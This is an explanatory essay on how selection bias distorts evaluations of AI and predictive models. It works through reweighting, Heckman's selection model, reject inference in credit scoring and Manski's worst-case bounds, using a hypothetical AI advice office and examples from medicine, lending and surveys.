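| Specificity (1 − false-positive rate) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Predictive value | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy (share of cases classified correctly) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
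| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| AUPRC | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Calibration | correct | correct | correct | correct | seems to overstate risk | seems to understate risk |

The pattern follows from how each metric is defined. Sensitivity uses only positive cases. If selection depends only on the outcome, the recorded positive cases are a random sample of all positive cases, so sensitivity remains correct. The same holds for specificity and AUROC. Calibration describes outcomes among cases with a given score, so it remains correct when selection depends only on the traits behind the score, but not when selection depends on the outcome.

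Predictive value fails in both situations, because either kind of selection can change the share of positive cases among those flagged.

Selection on the outcome leaves accuracy unchanged here only because sensitivity and specificity happen to be equal. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60%, accuracy is 75% when positive and negative cases are equally common, but it falls to 70% if half of the positive cases disappear. The calibration result also depends partly on the design, in which the classifier uses every trait that affects selection. A classifier that ignored the difficulty of cases could look well calibrated among an office's visitors but be miscalibrated for everyone else.

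Weighting recovered the true values in all five scenarios. In the last two, however, selection depended on the outcome, and the researchers used the actual selection probabilities, which they knew because they had programmed them. An evaluator cannot estimate such probabilities from the record, because the outcome is missing for the cases left out.

Selection is especially misleading when someone compares a new model with the one that chose the cases. Fertility clinics learn the outcome only for embryos they transfer. *Embryo selection with artificial intelligence* simulates two equally good models, each with an AUROC of 0.76 over all embryos. Among the embryos that the first model selected, its own AUROC drops to 0.59, while the second model's is still 0.74 if the two models' scores are only weakly correlated. The second model's accuracy is also higher, at 0.71 compared with 0.60. The first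 model does worse because the embryos it scored lowest have already been removed, which leaves a narrower range of its scores to separate good embryos from bad.

### Monitoring a model that hides its own outcomes

In the Stanford example, alerts against unnecessary laboratory tests keep the most predictable results out of the record. Corbin and colleagues considered weighting these cases by how often doctors ignore the alerts. They rejected the idea because doctors probably ignore alerts for reasons the hospital does not record, which would make the weights wrong.

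Their solution is to withhold some alerts at random. When a model is confident enough to trigger an alert, the software suppresses the alert with a fixed probability, such as 5%. If the alert is suppressed, the doctor orders the test as usual, and the evaluator gives the result a weight of 20 (1/0.05). Tests that would never trigger an alert keep a weight of 1. If a doctor overrides an alert that did appear, the evaluator discards the result, since the doctor's reasons are unknown. Whether a result is included then depends only on the model's prediction and a random number, and the hospital knows every probability exactly.

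If 4,000 of 10,000 orders would trigger an alert, withholding 5% of the alerts leads to about 200 tests that they might have prevented. In simulations of this with models that predict haematocrit, troponin and sodium results, the weighted AUROC matched the true one at every alert threshold and withholding rate tested, but it varied more between runs when fewer alerts were withheld.

I find this the most convincing use of weighting in the medical literature covered here, because it doesn't require guessing why doctors act as they do. However, the hospital learns only how well the model predicts tests that doctors wanted to order, and nothing about patients for whom no doctor considered a test. The simulation also used historical results, so it could not show whether doctors would order differently once they knew that some alerts were missing.

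### Carrying the estimate to a new place

An evaluator may want to know how a system would perform somewhere else. Suppose the council plans a branch in a town where 70% of cases are complex. The weights from the first town must now do two jobs, correcting for who came and for the different mix of cases, so the evaluator multiplies them:

weight = (share of the new population with traits X / share of the old one) × 1/π(X).

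For complex cases at the branch without AI, this is (0.70/0.425) × 8.5, or 14. The estimated error rate in the new town is 43% without AI and 38% with it. The extra step assumes that complex cases go wrong equally often in both towns.

A doubly robust version of this combined correction appeared in 2025 in *Double Machine Learning Evaluation Under Distribution Shift and Selection Bias* and then in full in *Beyond the Training Distribution*. The second paper tests it on records from American intensive care units, with a model trained at one hospital and evaluated for three others with different patients. The patients' traits were real, but the researchers simulated the outcomes so that they would know the correct answer. Their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. However, at two of them, a method that corrected for only one of the problems had a similar total error, and at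 the third, the results were too uncertain to rank the methods by total error.

They also applied it to real laboratory results, where outcomes exist only if a doctor ordered the test. The estimates differed between methods, sometimes substantially, but nobody knows which was closest to the truth. The recorded traits were demographics, details of the admission and the type of unit. A doctor who orders a heart test because a patient looks unwell is acting on something those traits don't capture. When the researchers added a hidden factor of this kind to a simulation, every estimator became biased, and the bias grew as the factor became stronger.

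Zou and colleagues address a different weakness, the small number of cases with known outcomes. A social media company might have people check a few thousand comments and let a language model label the rest. The method starts with the weighted estimate from the checked comments, then uses the language model's labels on all comments to reduce that estimate's random error. In large samples, the result is at least as precise as the estimate from checked comments alone, even if the language model labels poorly. They derive versions for sensitivity, the false-positive rate and AUROC. The method suits companies that choose which cases to check, because they know each case's probability of being checked. If users decide who gets checked, the company must again assume that it has recorded their reasons.

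### When people act on what the evaluator cannot see

Evaluators can rarely test that assumption, because the test requires the missing outcomes. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) studies an exception, a Norwegian survey about work during the 2020 lockdown. Statistics Norway sent the survey to a random sample of adults, and about 47% of those invited online completed it. Government registers contain the earnings and employment of everyone in the sample, so the researchers could compare participants with the whole population.

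Participants' average monthly earnings before the lockdown were 18% above the true figure among those offered no payment and 30% above it among those offered the largest incentive. Reweighting the answers, first by characteristics of people's municipalities and then by age, gender, immigration status and schooling, did little to close the gap, and some widely used versions widened it. This happened even though a careful analyst would choose these traits, which strongly predict both participation and work.

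Weighting can make an estimate worse. In an invented population of 100 young and 100 older people, half of each group is employed. Ten young people answer a survey, nine of them employed, and 50 older people answer, 30 of them employed. The raw employment rate is 39 of 60, or 65%. Weighting by age counts the two groups equally, so the estimate becomes the average of 90% and 60%, which is 75% and further from the true 50%. This happens because weighting gives more influence to the few young respondents, who were employed more often than young people overall, a difference that age does not capture.

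Medical tests raise the same difficulty, because doctors choose whom to test using information that a model lacks. Imagine 1,000 patients with normal electrocardiograms (ECGs), of whom 50 have a heart problem that an ECG cannot detect. Doctors test 45 of these 50 because of their symptoms, and 50 of the other 950, so 45 of the 95 tested patients have the problem. An evaluator who weights only by the ECG would conclude that 474 of the 1,000 have it, almost ten times the true number.

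*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) simulated this problem with models trained only on tested patients. When 70% of the illness was undetectable from the models' inputs, the models ranked untested patients worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.378. Weighting the training data by the recorded inputs did not change this. Weighting by the true testing probabilities, which included the doctors' additional information, raised the AUROC to 0.638.

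Real data fit this account. Three ECG models trained on patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive heart test, had AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770 for predicting which of these patients would need a procedure to restore blood flow. Among untested patients, the same models predicted serious cardiac events within 30 days with AUROCs of only 0.381 to 0.478. The difference in outcomes could explain some of the fall, but it is unlikely to explain why patients who had events tended to be ranked as lower risk than those who did not. Models trained on types of heart attack that tend to show on an ECG still had AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709 among untested patients, while one trained on unstable angina, which often doesn't show, had an AUROC of 0.310.

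Evaluators can at least compare the recorded traits of cases with and without outcomes, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) recommends. A large difference is a warning, but a small one is only weak reassurance, because people of the same age and income can still differ in what they know about their own case. Some researchers use expert judgment instead of trying to recover the outcomes from recorded traits. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), which concerns predictions of neurological recovery, uses experts' judgments of what would have happened to patients whose outcome is uncertain. Others model the hidden traits with a second equation or calculate how much those traits could bias the results.

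A more basic failure occurs when a database doesn't mark missing outcomes as missing. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* describes records that list untested patients as free of disease. Weighting cannot correct this, because the evaluator can't tell which outcomes are missing.

### Extreme weights

Even when the assumptions hold, weighting makes estimates less precise. At the branch without AI, 50 visitors represent all 425 people with complex cases, so chance variation among them is multiplied by 8.5. Weighting raises the standard error of that branch's error rate from 2.0 points to 3.2. The estimated effect of the AI adviser is the correct −5 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −12 to +2. Even with 1,000 eligible people per branch and a perfect record of difficulty, the office could not rule out that the adviser has no effect. If only 5 people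 with complex cases had come, each would have a weight of 85, and one more wrong answer among them would raise the estimated error rate for the whole population by 8.5 points.

Analysts often cap large weights to limit this instability, but a cap brings back some of the original bias. If the office capped weights at 4 and divided by the sum of the weights, its estimate without AI would fall from 32% to about 25%. The estimate with AI would stay at 27% because none of that branch's weights reaches the cap. The adviser would then appear to do harm again.

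It can be better to estimate the effect only for always-participants, who would come with or without the AI adviser. This requires no weights at the branch without AI and only modest ones at the other. The estimated effect is again −5 points, but the interval now runs from −9.6 to −0.4. The same visitors therefore provide reasonable evidence that the adviser helps always-participants, but much weaker evidence about the whole eligible population.

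## Heckman's selection model

Reweighting fails when people take part for reasons the evaluator has not recorded. Economists ran into this problem in the early 1970s when they studied women's pay. Surveys showed wages only for women with jobs, and a woman took a job only if the wage offered was worth more to her than her time at home. Women without jobs might have had low offers, or good offers that were still worth less to them than their time at home.

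Gronau (1973), in *Wage Comparisons*, used 1960 American census data on 26,530 married women to estimate what employers would have offered all of them. Gronau assumed that the logarithms of wage offers and of the value of time at home follow normal curves, and that the rest of the family's income affects whether a woman works but not what an employer would pay her. The table gives each group the same mix of ages and education.

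| Married women | Average hourly wage of those who worked | Estimated median offer to all |
|---|---|---|
| White, no children under 6 | $1.56 | $1.09 |
| White, one child under 6 | $1.81 | $1.08 |
| White, two or more children under 6 | $1.67 | $0.72 |
| Non-white, no children under 6 | $1.02 | $0.93 |

White mothers of two or more young children could earn 7% more than white women with none according to recorded wages, but 34% less according to the estimated offers. Using the estimated offers also shrinks the gap between white and non-white women without young children from 35% to 15%. Gronau presented these figures only as an illustration, and the correction for non-white women was not statistically significant, so the change in the racial gap is especially uncertain.

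In *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, Heckman (1977) developed a general method for correcting sample selection bias that requires little more than ordinary regression. The paper's final version appeared in 1979, and economists now call the method the Heckman correction.

### The two equations

The first equation describes the outcome each eligible person would have, whether or not anyone records it:

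Y = Xβ + U.

X stands for the person's recorded traits, β for the effects of those traits, and U for everything else that affects the outcome. The second equation describes participation. A person takes part if

Zγ + V > 0,

where Z contains the recorded traits that affect participation, γ their effects, and V the person's hidden reasons for taking part or staying away. Heckman's estimator assumes that U and V follow a joint normal distribution. V has a standard deviation of 1, U has a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between them is ρ. Reweighting in effect assumes that ρ is zero.

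The normal distribution makes it possible to work out how participants differ from everyone else. U splits into two parts, ρσV and a remainder unrelated to V. Participants are the people whose V is above −Zγ, so their average V is the average of the upper part of a normal curve. That average is

λ(Zγ) = φ(Zγ) / Φ(Zγ),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point and Φ is the share of the curve below it, which here equals the participation rate. The average outcome among participants is therefore

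Xβ + ρσ × λ(Zγ).

Statisticians call λ the inverse Mills ratio. It is 2.06 when 5% of people take part and 0.11 when 95% do, so the extra term is close to zero when almost everyone is in the record.

Suppose staff at the advice office give each piece of advice an error score from 0 (no mistakes) to 100, and the average for everyone eligible would be 50 with or without the AI adviser. Suppose also that ρσ is −10, because the people keenest to come tend to have simpler problems. At the branch without AI, 40% of people come and λ is 0.966, so the average recorded score is 50 − 9.66 = 40.34. At the AI branch, 60% come and λ is 0.644, so the average is 43.56. The recorded score is 3.2 points worse at the AI branch, even though the average for everyone eligible is the same.

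### Estimating the model

An ordinary regression on participants omits the extra term and attributes part of it to the recorded traits. Heckman's two-step estimator puts the term back:

1. Using everyone eligible, estimate how recorded traits affect participation with a probit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes that uses the normal curve. Then calculate λ for each participant.
2. Using participants only, regress the outcome on X and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ.

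If that coefficient is zero, the hidden reasons for taking part are unrelated to the outcome and a plain regression is enough. Otherwise, the usual standard errors are wrong, partly because λ is an estimate. Heckman derived a formula to correct them.

The first step requires data on people who did not take part. Heckman distinguishes a "censored" sample, in which researchers can estimate each person's chance of being observed, from a "truncated" one, in which they can't. If a chat service's evaluators have no data on people who never open it, their sample is truncated and they cannot calculate λ without outside information. Heckman also notes that analysts can cause selection themselves by discarding incomplete records, as when an evaluator studies only customers with a full year of data.

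The alternative is to estimate both equations at once by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed data most probable. A person who stays away contributes 1 − Φ(Zγ) to the likelihood. A participant contributes

(1/σ) × φ(e) × Φ((Zγ + ρe) / √(1 − ρ²)), where e = (Y − Xβ)/σ.

The first two factors measure how likely the person's outcome is, and the last measures how likely someone with that outcome is to take part. This version makes fuller use of the normality assumption, so its estimates are more precise when the assumption holds.

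The manual entry for *heckman*, a command in the statistics program Stata, fits the model to invented data on 2,000 women, of whom 1,343 work. Maximum likelihood gives a correlation of 0.70 and a ρσ of 4.2, while the two-step method gives 0.67 and 4.0. The working women earn 23.7 an hour on average. The maximum-likelihood coefficients predict about 21.2 for a woman with the average age and education of all 2,000, so the working women's average overstates what a typical woman could earn by about 12%.

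Heckman studied data on 1,735 white married American women aged 30 to 44, of whom 812 worked in 1966. Correcting for selection barely changed the estimated effects of education and experience on wages, but it considerably changed estimates of how many hours women work.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

Wrong advice is a yes-or-no outcome, so the first equation needs a threshold as well. In the probit version, a person gets wrong advice if Xβ + U is above zero, and U has a standard deviation of 1. The probability that a person both comes and gets wrong advice is then

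Φ₂(Xβ, Zγ; ρ),

where Φ₂ is the joint distribution function of two standard normal variables with correlation ρ. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, credit this version to work by Meng and Schmidt in 1985. Software estimates the two equations together, because simply adding λ to a second probit model is only an approximation.

The error rates estimated from the office's original figures depend heavily on ρ. The model has three unknowns (the correlation and each branch's error rate for everyone eligible), but the office recorded only two error rates, 20% and 25%. Each of the first three rows below fits these records perfectly, so the office can choose any of them.

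| Correlation | Wrong advice without AI, everyone eligible | Wrong advice with AI, everyone eligible | Apparent effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 25.0% | +5.0 points |
| −0.35 | 32.0% | 33.5% | +1.5 points |
| −0.50 | 38.8% | 38.0% | −0.8 points |
| Truth | 32.0% | 27.0% | −5.0 points |

A correlation of −0.35 gives the right estimate for the branch without AI, but an estimate 6.5 points too high for the branch with AI. The correct estimate there would require a correlation of about −0.09. The mismatch arises because, in the model, the risk of wrong advice either rises steadily or falls steadily as people become more reluctant to come. No single correlation can produce the pattern at the office, where the risk without AI is 20% for always-participants, 50% for drawn-in people and 35% for people who never come.

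### A variable that affects only participation

Even when the normality assumption is correct, a manager cannot tell from average error scores of 40.34 and 43.56 how much of the difference comes from worse advice and how much from harder cases.

Suppose the branch without AI sends reminder letters to half of its eligible people, chosen by lottery. A letter raises participation from 40% to 60% but cannot affect the quality of advice. Visitors without a letter score 40.34 on average, and visitors with one score 43.56. The score is 3.22 higher in the group with letters and λ is 0.322 lower, so ρσ must be 3.22 / −0.322, or −10. Removing the extra term gives 40.34 + 9.66 = 50, the correct average for everyone eligible. If the same ρσ applies at the AI branch, its corrected score is 43.56 + 6.44, also 50, and the manager can conclude that the adviser had no effect on scores.

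The letters are an instrument, and finding a valid instrument is difficult even in the standard example of women's wages. Stata's example of an instrument is the number of children at home, which is assumed to affect whether women work but not the wages employers offer them. Gronau allowed children to affect wage offers, since time away from work can erode skills, and estimated that having two or more young children reduced those offers by a third.

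The model can produce estimates without such a variable, because λ is a curve and the effects of recorded traits are usually modeled as straight lines. But between participation rates of 30% and 70%, λ is almost straight too, staying within about 0.03 of a line drawn between its values at those two rates. With a ρσ of −10, the whole correction would depend on detecting a bend of 0.3 points in the error score and attributing it to selection. A slight curve in the true effect of age or income could produce the same bend.

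When λ is close to a linear function of the traits used to calculate it, the regression cannot easily separate its effect from theirs. This near-collinearity increases standard errors, and small changes to the data can reverse the result. Stata's manual says of estimates that depend on the normal curve alone, "It would be difficult for anyone to take such results seriously".

The maximum-likelihood version can also fail by producing estimates that look far more precise than they are. Stata gives an example with a simulated sample of 150 people, 63 of them with recorded outcomes, drawn from a process that satisfies the model's assumptions. The software estimates a correlation of exactly 1 and reports one coefficient as 0.897 with a standard error of 0.0002, which is impossibly precise for 63 outcomes with this much random variation. Other random samples from the same process cause no trouble,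 so an evaluator who gets a correlation at or very near 1 or −1 should not use the estimates.

### Simulation evidence and weaker assumptions

Puhani (2000), in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique*, reviewed simulation studies, where estimates can be compared with known true values. Maximum likelihood did best when collinearity was not a problem, and the two-step method also gave reasonable results. When collinearity was a problem, an ordinary regression on participants was the most robust of the simple methods. Puhani therefore recommends checking for collinearity before choosing an estimator.

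An evaluator can check for collinearity by regressing λ on the traits in the outcome equation and seeing how much of its variation they explain. If they explain nearly all of it, the correction may add more error than it removes. The uncorrected figure could also be wrong, because a regression on participants can give similar results from one sample to the next and still be wrong about everyone else.

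The standard model also assumes that U has the same spread for everybody, but error scores probably vary more for complex cases than for simple ones. Van Ophem proved in *Heteroscedasticity in selectivity models* (1992) that ignoring such differences makes the maximum-likelihood estimates inconsistent, meaning that they don't converge to the true values even as the sample grows without limit.

Semiparametric methods address these criticisms by dropping the assumption of normality. They replace ρσ × λ with an unknown function of the participation rate, g(π), whose shape can be estimated from the data. Two participants with different recorded traits but the same π have the same g(π), so comparing their outcomes cancels this term and leaves the effect of the traits.

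The reminder letters allow a comparison of this kind. If everyone received a letter, 60% of people would come to either branch. If the letters attract the same 200 people per 1,000 as the AI adviser does, the branch without AI records 180 errors among 600 visitors, or 30%. The AI branch's rate is 25%, so the office finds the correct effect of −5 points without assuming normal curves. If the letters instead attract 200 people who would never come for the AI adviser, the branch without AI records 150 errors among 600 visitors, also 25%, and the adviser seems to have no effect. Like Heckman's model, this method still assumes that people can be ranked in a single order of willingness to take part, so that any two ways of reaching 60% bring in the same people.

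Dropping the normal curve also makes it impossible to separate a constant in the outcome equation from a constant in g(π), so these methods can estimate the effects of traits but not the overall level of the outcome. An evaluator who wants the error rate for everyone eligible needs some group in which nearly everybody takes part, or an assumption about how to extrapolate to one. An evaluator can also drop the distributional assumption altogether and accept a range of answers.

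### Credit scoring

Lenders have worked on a practical version of this problem for decades. They use models called scorecards to predict whether an applicant will repay, but they observe repayment only for the applicants they accept. Attempts to estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid are called "reject inference."

Most studies of reject inference test their methods on accepted applicants, although the methods are meant to infer how rejected applicants would have repaid. Kozodoi and colleagues used data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused. Of these borrowers, 66% defaulted, meaning they fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 39% of those the company had accepted normally. Monedo usually accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants, so if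 the random sample is representative, roughly 73% to 84% of the people it rejected would have defaulted.

The researchers trained scorecards with several corrections and tested each on the random sample. Three of the five authors worked at Monedo during the research. In the table, AUROC again measures how well a model ranks cases. The default rate is the average among the applicants each scorecard would accept if the lender took the best 20% to 40%.

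| Training method | AUROC | Default rate among accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted applicants only, no correction | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Probit version of Heckman's model | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Two-step Heckman, probit for both steps | 0.742 | 30.3% |
| Two-step Heckman, machine learning for the second step | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

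The two ordinary Heckman models did much worse than no correction, but the comparison is not entirely fair because they used about 60 recorded traits in a simple formula, while the uncorrected scorecard used 2,409 traits and a more powerful algorithm. The fourth row is more informative because it adds λ to that same algorithm. There, the default rate fell by less than 0.1 points, with a standard error of about 0.2 points for each scorecard, so the correction made no detectable difference.

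Bias-aware self-learning, the researchers' own method, did best. It discards rejected applicants who are either very similar to accepted ones or very different from them. A simple model then predicts outcomes for the remaining applicants, and the scorecard is trained on its most confident predictions as well as the real outcomes. The researchers deliberately left some of the bias in place because they found that the error added by predicting an outcome for every rejected applicant outweighed the benefit.

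A simulation helps explain when Heckman's model is useful. The researchers created applicants with three traits, hid one trait from the scorecard, and let simulated loan officers override a share of the scorecard's decisions based on it. With no overrides, Heckman's model predicted very poorly. Once officers overrode more than about 20% of decisions, it outperformed self-learning. Kozodoi and colleagues attribute the poor results to the close link between acceptance and repayment when a scorecard is accurate. The lack of an instrument probably contributes, since an automated lender accepts people based on the same traits that predict repayment. Monedo's approvals were fully automated, which would explain why the correction achieved so little there.

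AI services that people choose for themselves are more like the lender with many overrides, because users choose for reasons that no database contains. Heckman's model is better suited to those services in principle, but evaluating them still requires something like the reminder letters.

A lender that accepts nearly everyone has few missing outcomes, so there is less to correct. In the simulations, self-learning improved the scorecard only when the lender accepted fewer than about 20% of applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues cite a 2004 finding by Crook and Banasik that the gains from reweighting also shrink as acceptance rises.

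Selection harmed the evaluation of scorecards more than their training. In one simulation, testing a scorecard on accepted applicants predicted a default rate of 1.4% among future borrowers, when the true rate was 21%. On the Monedo data, AUROC estimates from accepted applicants typically missed the true value by 0.123, and reweighting did no better, at 0.128. The researchers reduced the error to 0.011 by including rejected applicants in the test. They used existing credit scores to give each rejected applicant a probability of default, drew random outcomes from those probabilities many times, and averaged the results. They estimated that better evaluation would add about $29 to the profit on a $375 loan, compared with $3 for better training.

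These imputed outcomes depend on credit scores trained on accepted applicants. In the simulations, even quite inaccurate scores gave better estimates than ignoring rejected applicants, but the estimates became less accurate when hidden traits influenced acceptance. The study used Heckman's model only to train scorecards, so it does not show how well the model would estimate a default rate for all applicants.

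## Worst-case bounds

Kozodoi and colleagues filled in rejected applicants' missing outcomes with informed guesses. An evaluator who doesn't trust any guess can instead fill them in twice, first with the lowest possible value and then with the highest. At the branch without AI, 600 of the 1,000 eligible people stayed away, and staff recorded 80 cases of wrong advice among the rest. The error rate for everyone eligible is 8% (80 in 1,000) if the branch would have advised all 600 correctly, and 68% (680 in 1,000) if it would have advised them all wrongly. The true rate must lie between these two values, whatever made people stay away.

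Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, derived the general formula. The journal version appeared in 1989, and economists now call the results Manski bounds. The derivation starts by splitting the average for everyone eligible into two parts:

average outcome = (average among participants) × P(S = 1) + (average among everyone else) × P(S = 0).

The records supply every term except the average among everyone else. If no outcome can be lower than K₀ or higher than K₁, that average can't be either. Putting in each limit gives

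lower bound = (average among participants) × P(S = 1) + K₀ × P(S = 0)

upper bound = (average among participants) × P(S = 1) + K₁ × P(S = 0).

The difference between the upper and lower bounds is (K₁ − K₀) × P(S = 0), the outcome's range times the missing share. For a yes-or-no outcome such as wrong advice, the range is 1, so the width equals the missing share. A larger sample would reduce the effect of chance but wouldn't narrow the bounds. With ten times as many eligible people, 60% of the outcomes would still be missing and the bounds would still be 60 percentage points apart.

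| Per 1,000 eligible people | Recorded errors | Missing outcomes | Lowest error rate | Highest error rate | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 80 | 600 | 8% | 68% | 32% |
| With AI | 150 | 400 | 15% | 55% | 27% |

The lowest possible effect of the adviser combines the best case with AI and the worst case without it, which gives 15% − 68% = −53 points. The highest is 55% − 8% = +47 points. The true effect of −5 points is in this interval, but so are a large benefit and a large harm. No records from these two branches could have shown whether the adviser helps, because the interval can exclude zero only if the two participation rates add up to more than 100%, and here they are 40% and 60%. Economists often call the bounds for randomised trials like this one Horowitz–Manski bounds, after Manski's later work with the economist Joel Horowitz.

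Manski's *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026) restates a related result from 1990 about people who choose their own treatment. Suppose that, of 1,000 visitors to a single office, 600 choose the AI adviser and 150 of them get wrong advice, while 400 choose a human and 80 of them get wrong advice. Staff record every outcome, but nobody knows how the 600 would have fared with a human or the 400 with the AI adviser. The bounds on the share getting wrong advice are therefore the same as before, 15% to 55% if everyone used AI and 8% to 68% if nobody did. Without a lottery, the interval for the effect on a yes-or-no outcome is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, even if the records are complete.

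The bounds are more useful when the question is about a single rate. In Manski's first example, researchers interviewed 106 homeless men in Minneapolis in December 1985 and found 64 of them again six months later, 21 of whom had a home. Since any number of the 42 men they didn't find could also have had a home, the total was between 21 and 63 of the 106, or 20% to 59%. The researchers found 14 of the 31 women they had interviewed, 3 of whom had a home, so the range for women was 10% to 65%.

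The method needs an outcome with known limits. The cost of a case has no obvious maximum, so a few very high costs among the missing cases could make the average arbitrarily high. An evaluator can still bound the share of cases that cost more than £1,000, because whether a case exceeds that amount is a yes-or-no outcome. Manski suggests that economists may have overlooked these bounds because they mostly studied the logarithm of wages, which has no obvious upper limit.

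### The ACCESS trial

The ACCESS trial by Wolf and colleagues shows how little a trial can establish when many outcomes are missing. It enrolled 164 patients aged 8 to 21 at two sites of a Johns Hopkins diabetes centre for young people. None had known eye disease or had received an eye exam in the previous six months. The trial randomly assigned 81 patients to an AI eye exam, which took 5 to 10 minutes during their clinic visit. Staff referred the other 83 to an eye care provider and explained why the exam mattered. The analysis left out one of the 83, who had joined another eye screening study by mistake.

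All 81 patients in the AI arm completed the exam, and the system flagged 25 of them. In the control arm, 18 of 82 patients had an exam within six months, and none of those 18 had diabetic eye disease. The records therefore show positive results for 31% of examined patients in the AI arm and none in the control arm.

The worst-case bounds for the disease rate in the control arm are very wide, from 0% if none of the 64 patients without an exam had the disease to 78% (64 of 82) if all of them did. These bounds apply to the patients in the trial, and an estimate for similar patients elsewhere would also have to allow for chance.

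The AI arm has no missing exams, but a flag is not a diagnosis. A retina specialist reviewed the system's photographs, and judged against that review, the system had an estimated sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%. If d patients had the disease, the system would flag all of them and 21.1% of the rest, so

d + 0.211 × (81 − d) = 25,

which gives a d of about 10. The other 15 flags would be false alarms, and the disease rate would be about 12%. At that rate, finding no disease among 18 patients would happen by chance with a probability of (1 − 10/81)¹⁸, or about one time in eleven. Wolf and colleagues report neither the 10 cases nor the one-in-eleven chance. Both are simple arithmetic on their published figures.

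The absence of disease among the 18 is therefore only weak evidence that the patients who went for an exam were healthier. The 12% is also uncertain. Earlier studies cited in the paper found eye disease in 4% to 9% of young people with type 1 diabetes and 4% to 15% of those with type 2. If the true rate were 6%, 18 exams would find no disease about one time in three. The specialist worked from the same photographs as the AI system, so both would miss any disease the photographs didn't show.

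The lottery supports a much better estimate for the control arm than 0% to 78%. An eye exam can't cause diabetic eye disease, so the two arms should have the same disease rate, apart from chance. About 10 of the 82 control patients probably had the disease, all of them among the 64 who had no exam. This reasoning works because everyone in the AI arm had an exam and the exam doesn't affect the outcome, but neither is true of the advice office.

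### Assumptions about direction

Evaluators often know something about the people who are missing. Early in the pandemic, Manski and Molinari (2020) used such knowledge in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*. Only about 0.5% of people in Illinois, 1.7% in New York and 1.2% in Italy had taken a test, so the worst-case bounds on the infection rate were more than 98 percentage points apart in all three places.

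Doctors mostly tested people who had symptoms or had been near an infected person. Manski and Molinari therefore assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people. They also assumed that positive results were always right and that between 10% and 40% of negative results were wrong. Under these assumptions, the infection rate by 6 April 2020 was between 0.1% and 51.7% in Illinois, 0.8% and 64.5% in New York, and 0.3% and 51.0% in Italy. Much of the remaining uncertainty was about the accuracy of the tests. If the tests had been perfectly accurate, the upper bound for Illinois would have been about 20%.

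Even these wide ranges were informative. In Italy, 12.5% of people with a confirmed infection had died. Using the same assumptions, Manski and Molinari found that at most 8.6% of all infected people had died, so the death rate among confirmed cases overstated the rate among everyone infected.

Staff at the advice office might assume that people who stay away would get wrong advice at least as often as visitors do, perhaps because those with the messiest problems find it hardest to come. If so, the true error rate is between 20% and 68% without AI and between 25% and 55% with it, so the AI adviser could change the error rate by anywhere from −43 to +35 percentage points.

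Staff could also assume the opposite, that people stay away because their problems are simple enough to solve at home. The ranges are then much narrower, 8% to 20% without AI and 15% to 25% with it, but neither contains the true rate. The office's records fit both assumptions equally well, so staff can't tell from them that the narrower ranges are wrong.

### Capping the influence of hidden traits

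Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, limit the size of the difference as well as its direction. Consider people with the same recorded traits x. Let μ(x) be the error rate among those who take part, π(x) the share who take part, and δ(x) the difference between the error rate of those who stay away and μ(x). The error rate for everyone with these traits is

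μ(x) + (1 − π(x)) × δ(x).

Reweighting assumes that δ(x) is zero. The worst-case bounds allow any δ(x) that keeps the missing people's error rate between 0% and 100%. An evaluator can choose an assumption between these extremes, for instance that the missing people's error rate is between μ(x) and Γ times μ(x). The next table applies this assumption to the advice office, with no recorded traits.

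| Assumption about people who stay away | Without AI | With AI | Effect of AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same error rate as visitors (Γ = 1) | 20% | 25% | +5 |
| Up to 1.5 times as high | 20% to 26% | 25% to 30% | −1 to +10 |
| Up to 2 times as high | 20% to 32% | 25% to 35% | −7 to +15 |
| At least as high, with no cap | 20% to 68% | 25% to 55% | −43 to +35 |
| No assumption | 8% to 68% | 15% to 55% | −53 to +47 |

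The manager's conclusion that the adviser does harm holds only while Γ is below about 1.42. Above this breakdown value, the interval includes zero. The manager can ask whether the people who stay away might plausibly get wrong advice 1.42 times as often as visitors, which is easier to discuss than a correlation between hidden terms. At the branch without AI, the true ratio is 2. If staff had recorded each case's difficulty and applied the cap separately to simple and complex cases, the true ratio would be 1 within each group, so better records make a low cap more believable.

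Measures such as sensitivity need more care, because a missing outcome can change both the number of cases detected and the total number of cases. Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients. Doctors test 100 of the flagged patients and find 50 ill, and they test 200 of the unflagged patients and find 10 ill. Among tested patients, sensitivity is 50 of 60, or 83%. In the worst case, all 100 untested flagged patients are healthy and all 600 untested unflagged patients are ill, so sensitivity is 50 of 660, or 8%. In the best case, the reverse is true and sensitivity is 150 of 160, or 94%. If the illness rate among untested patients in each group is between half and twice the rate among tested patients in that group, the range narrows to between 52% and 86%.

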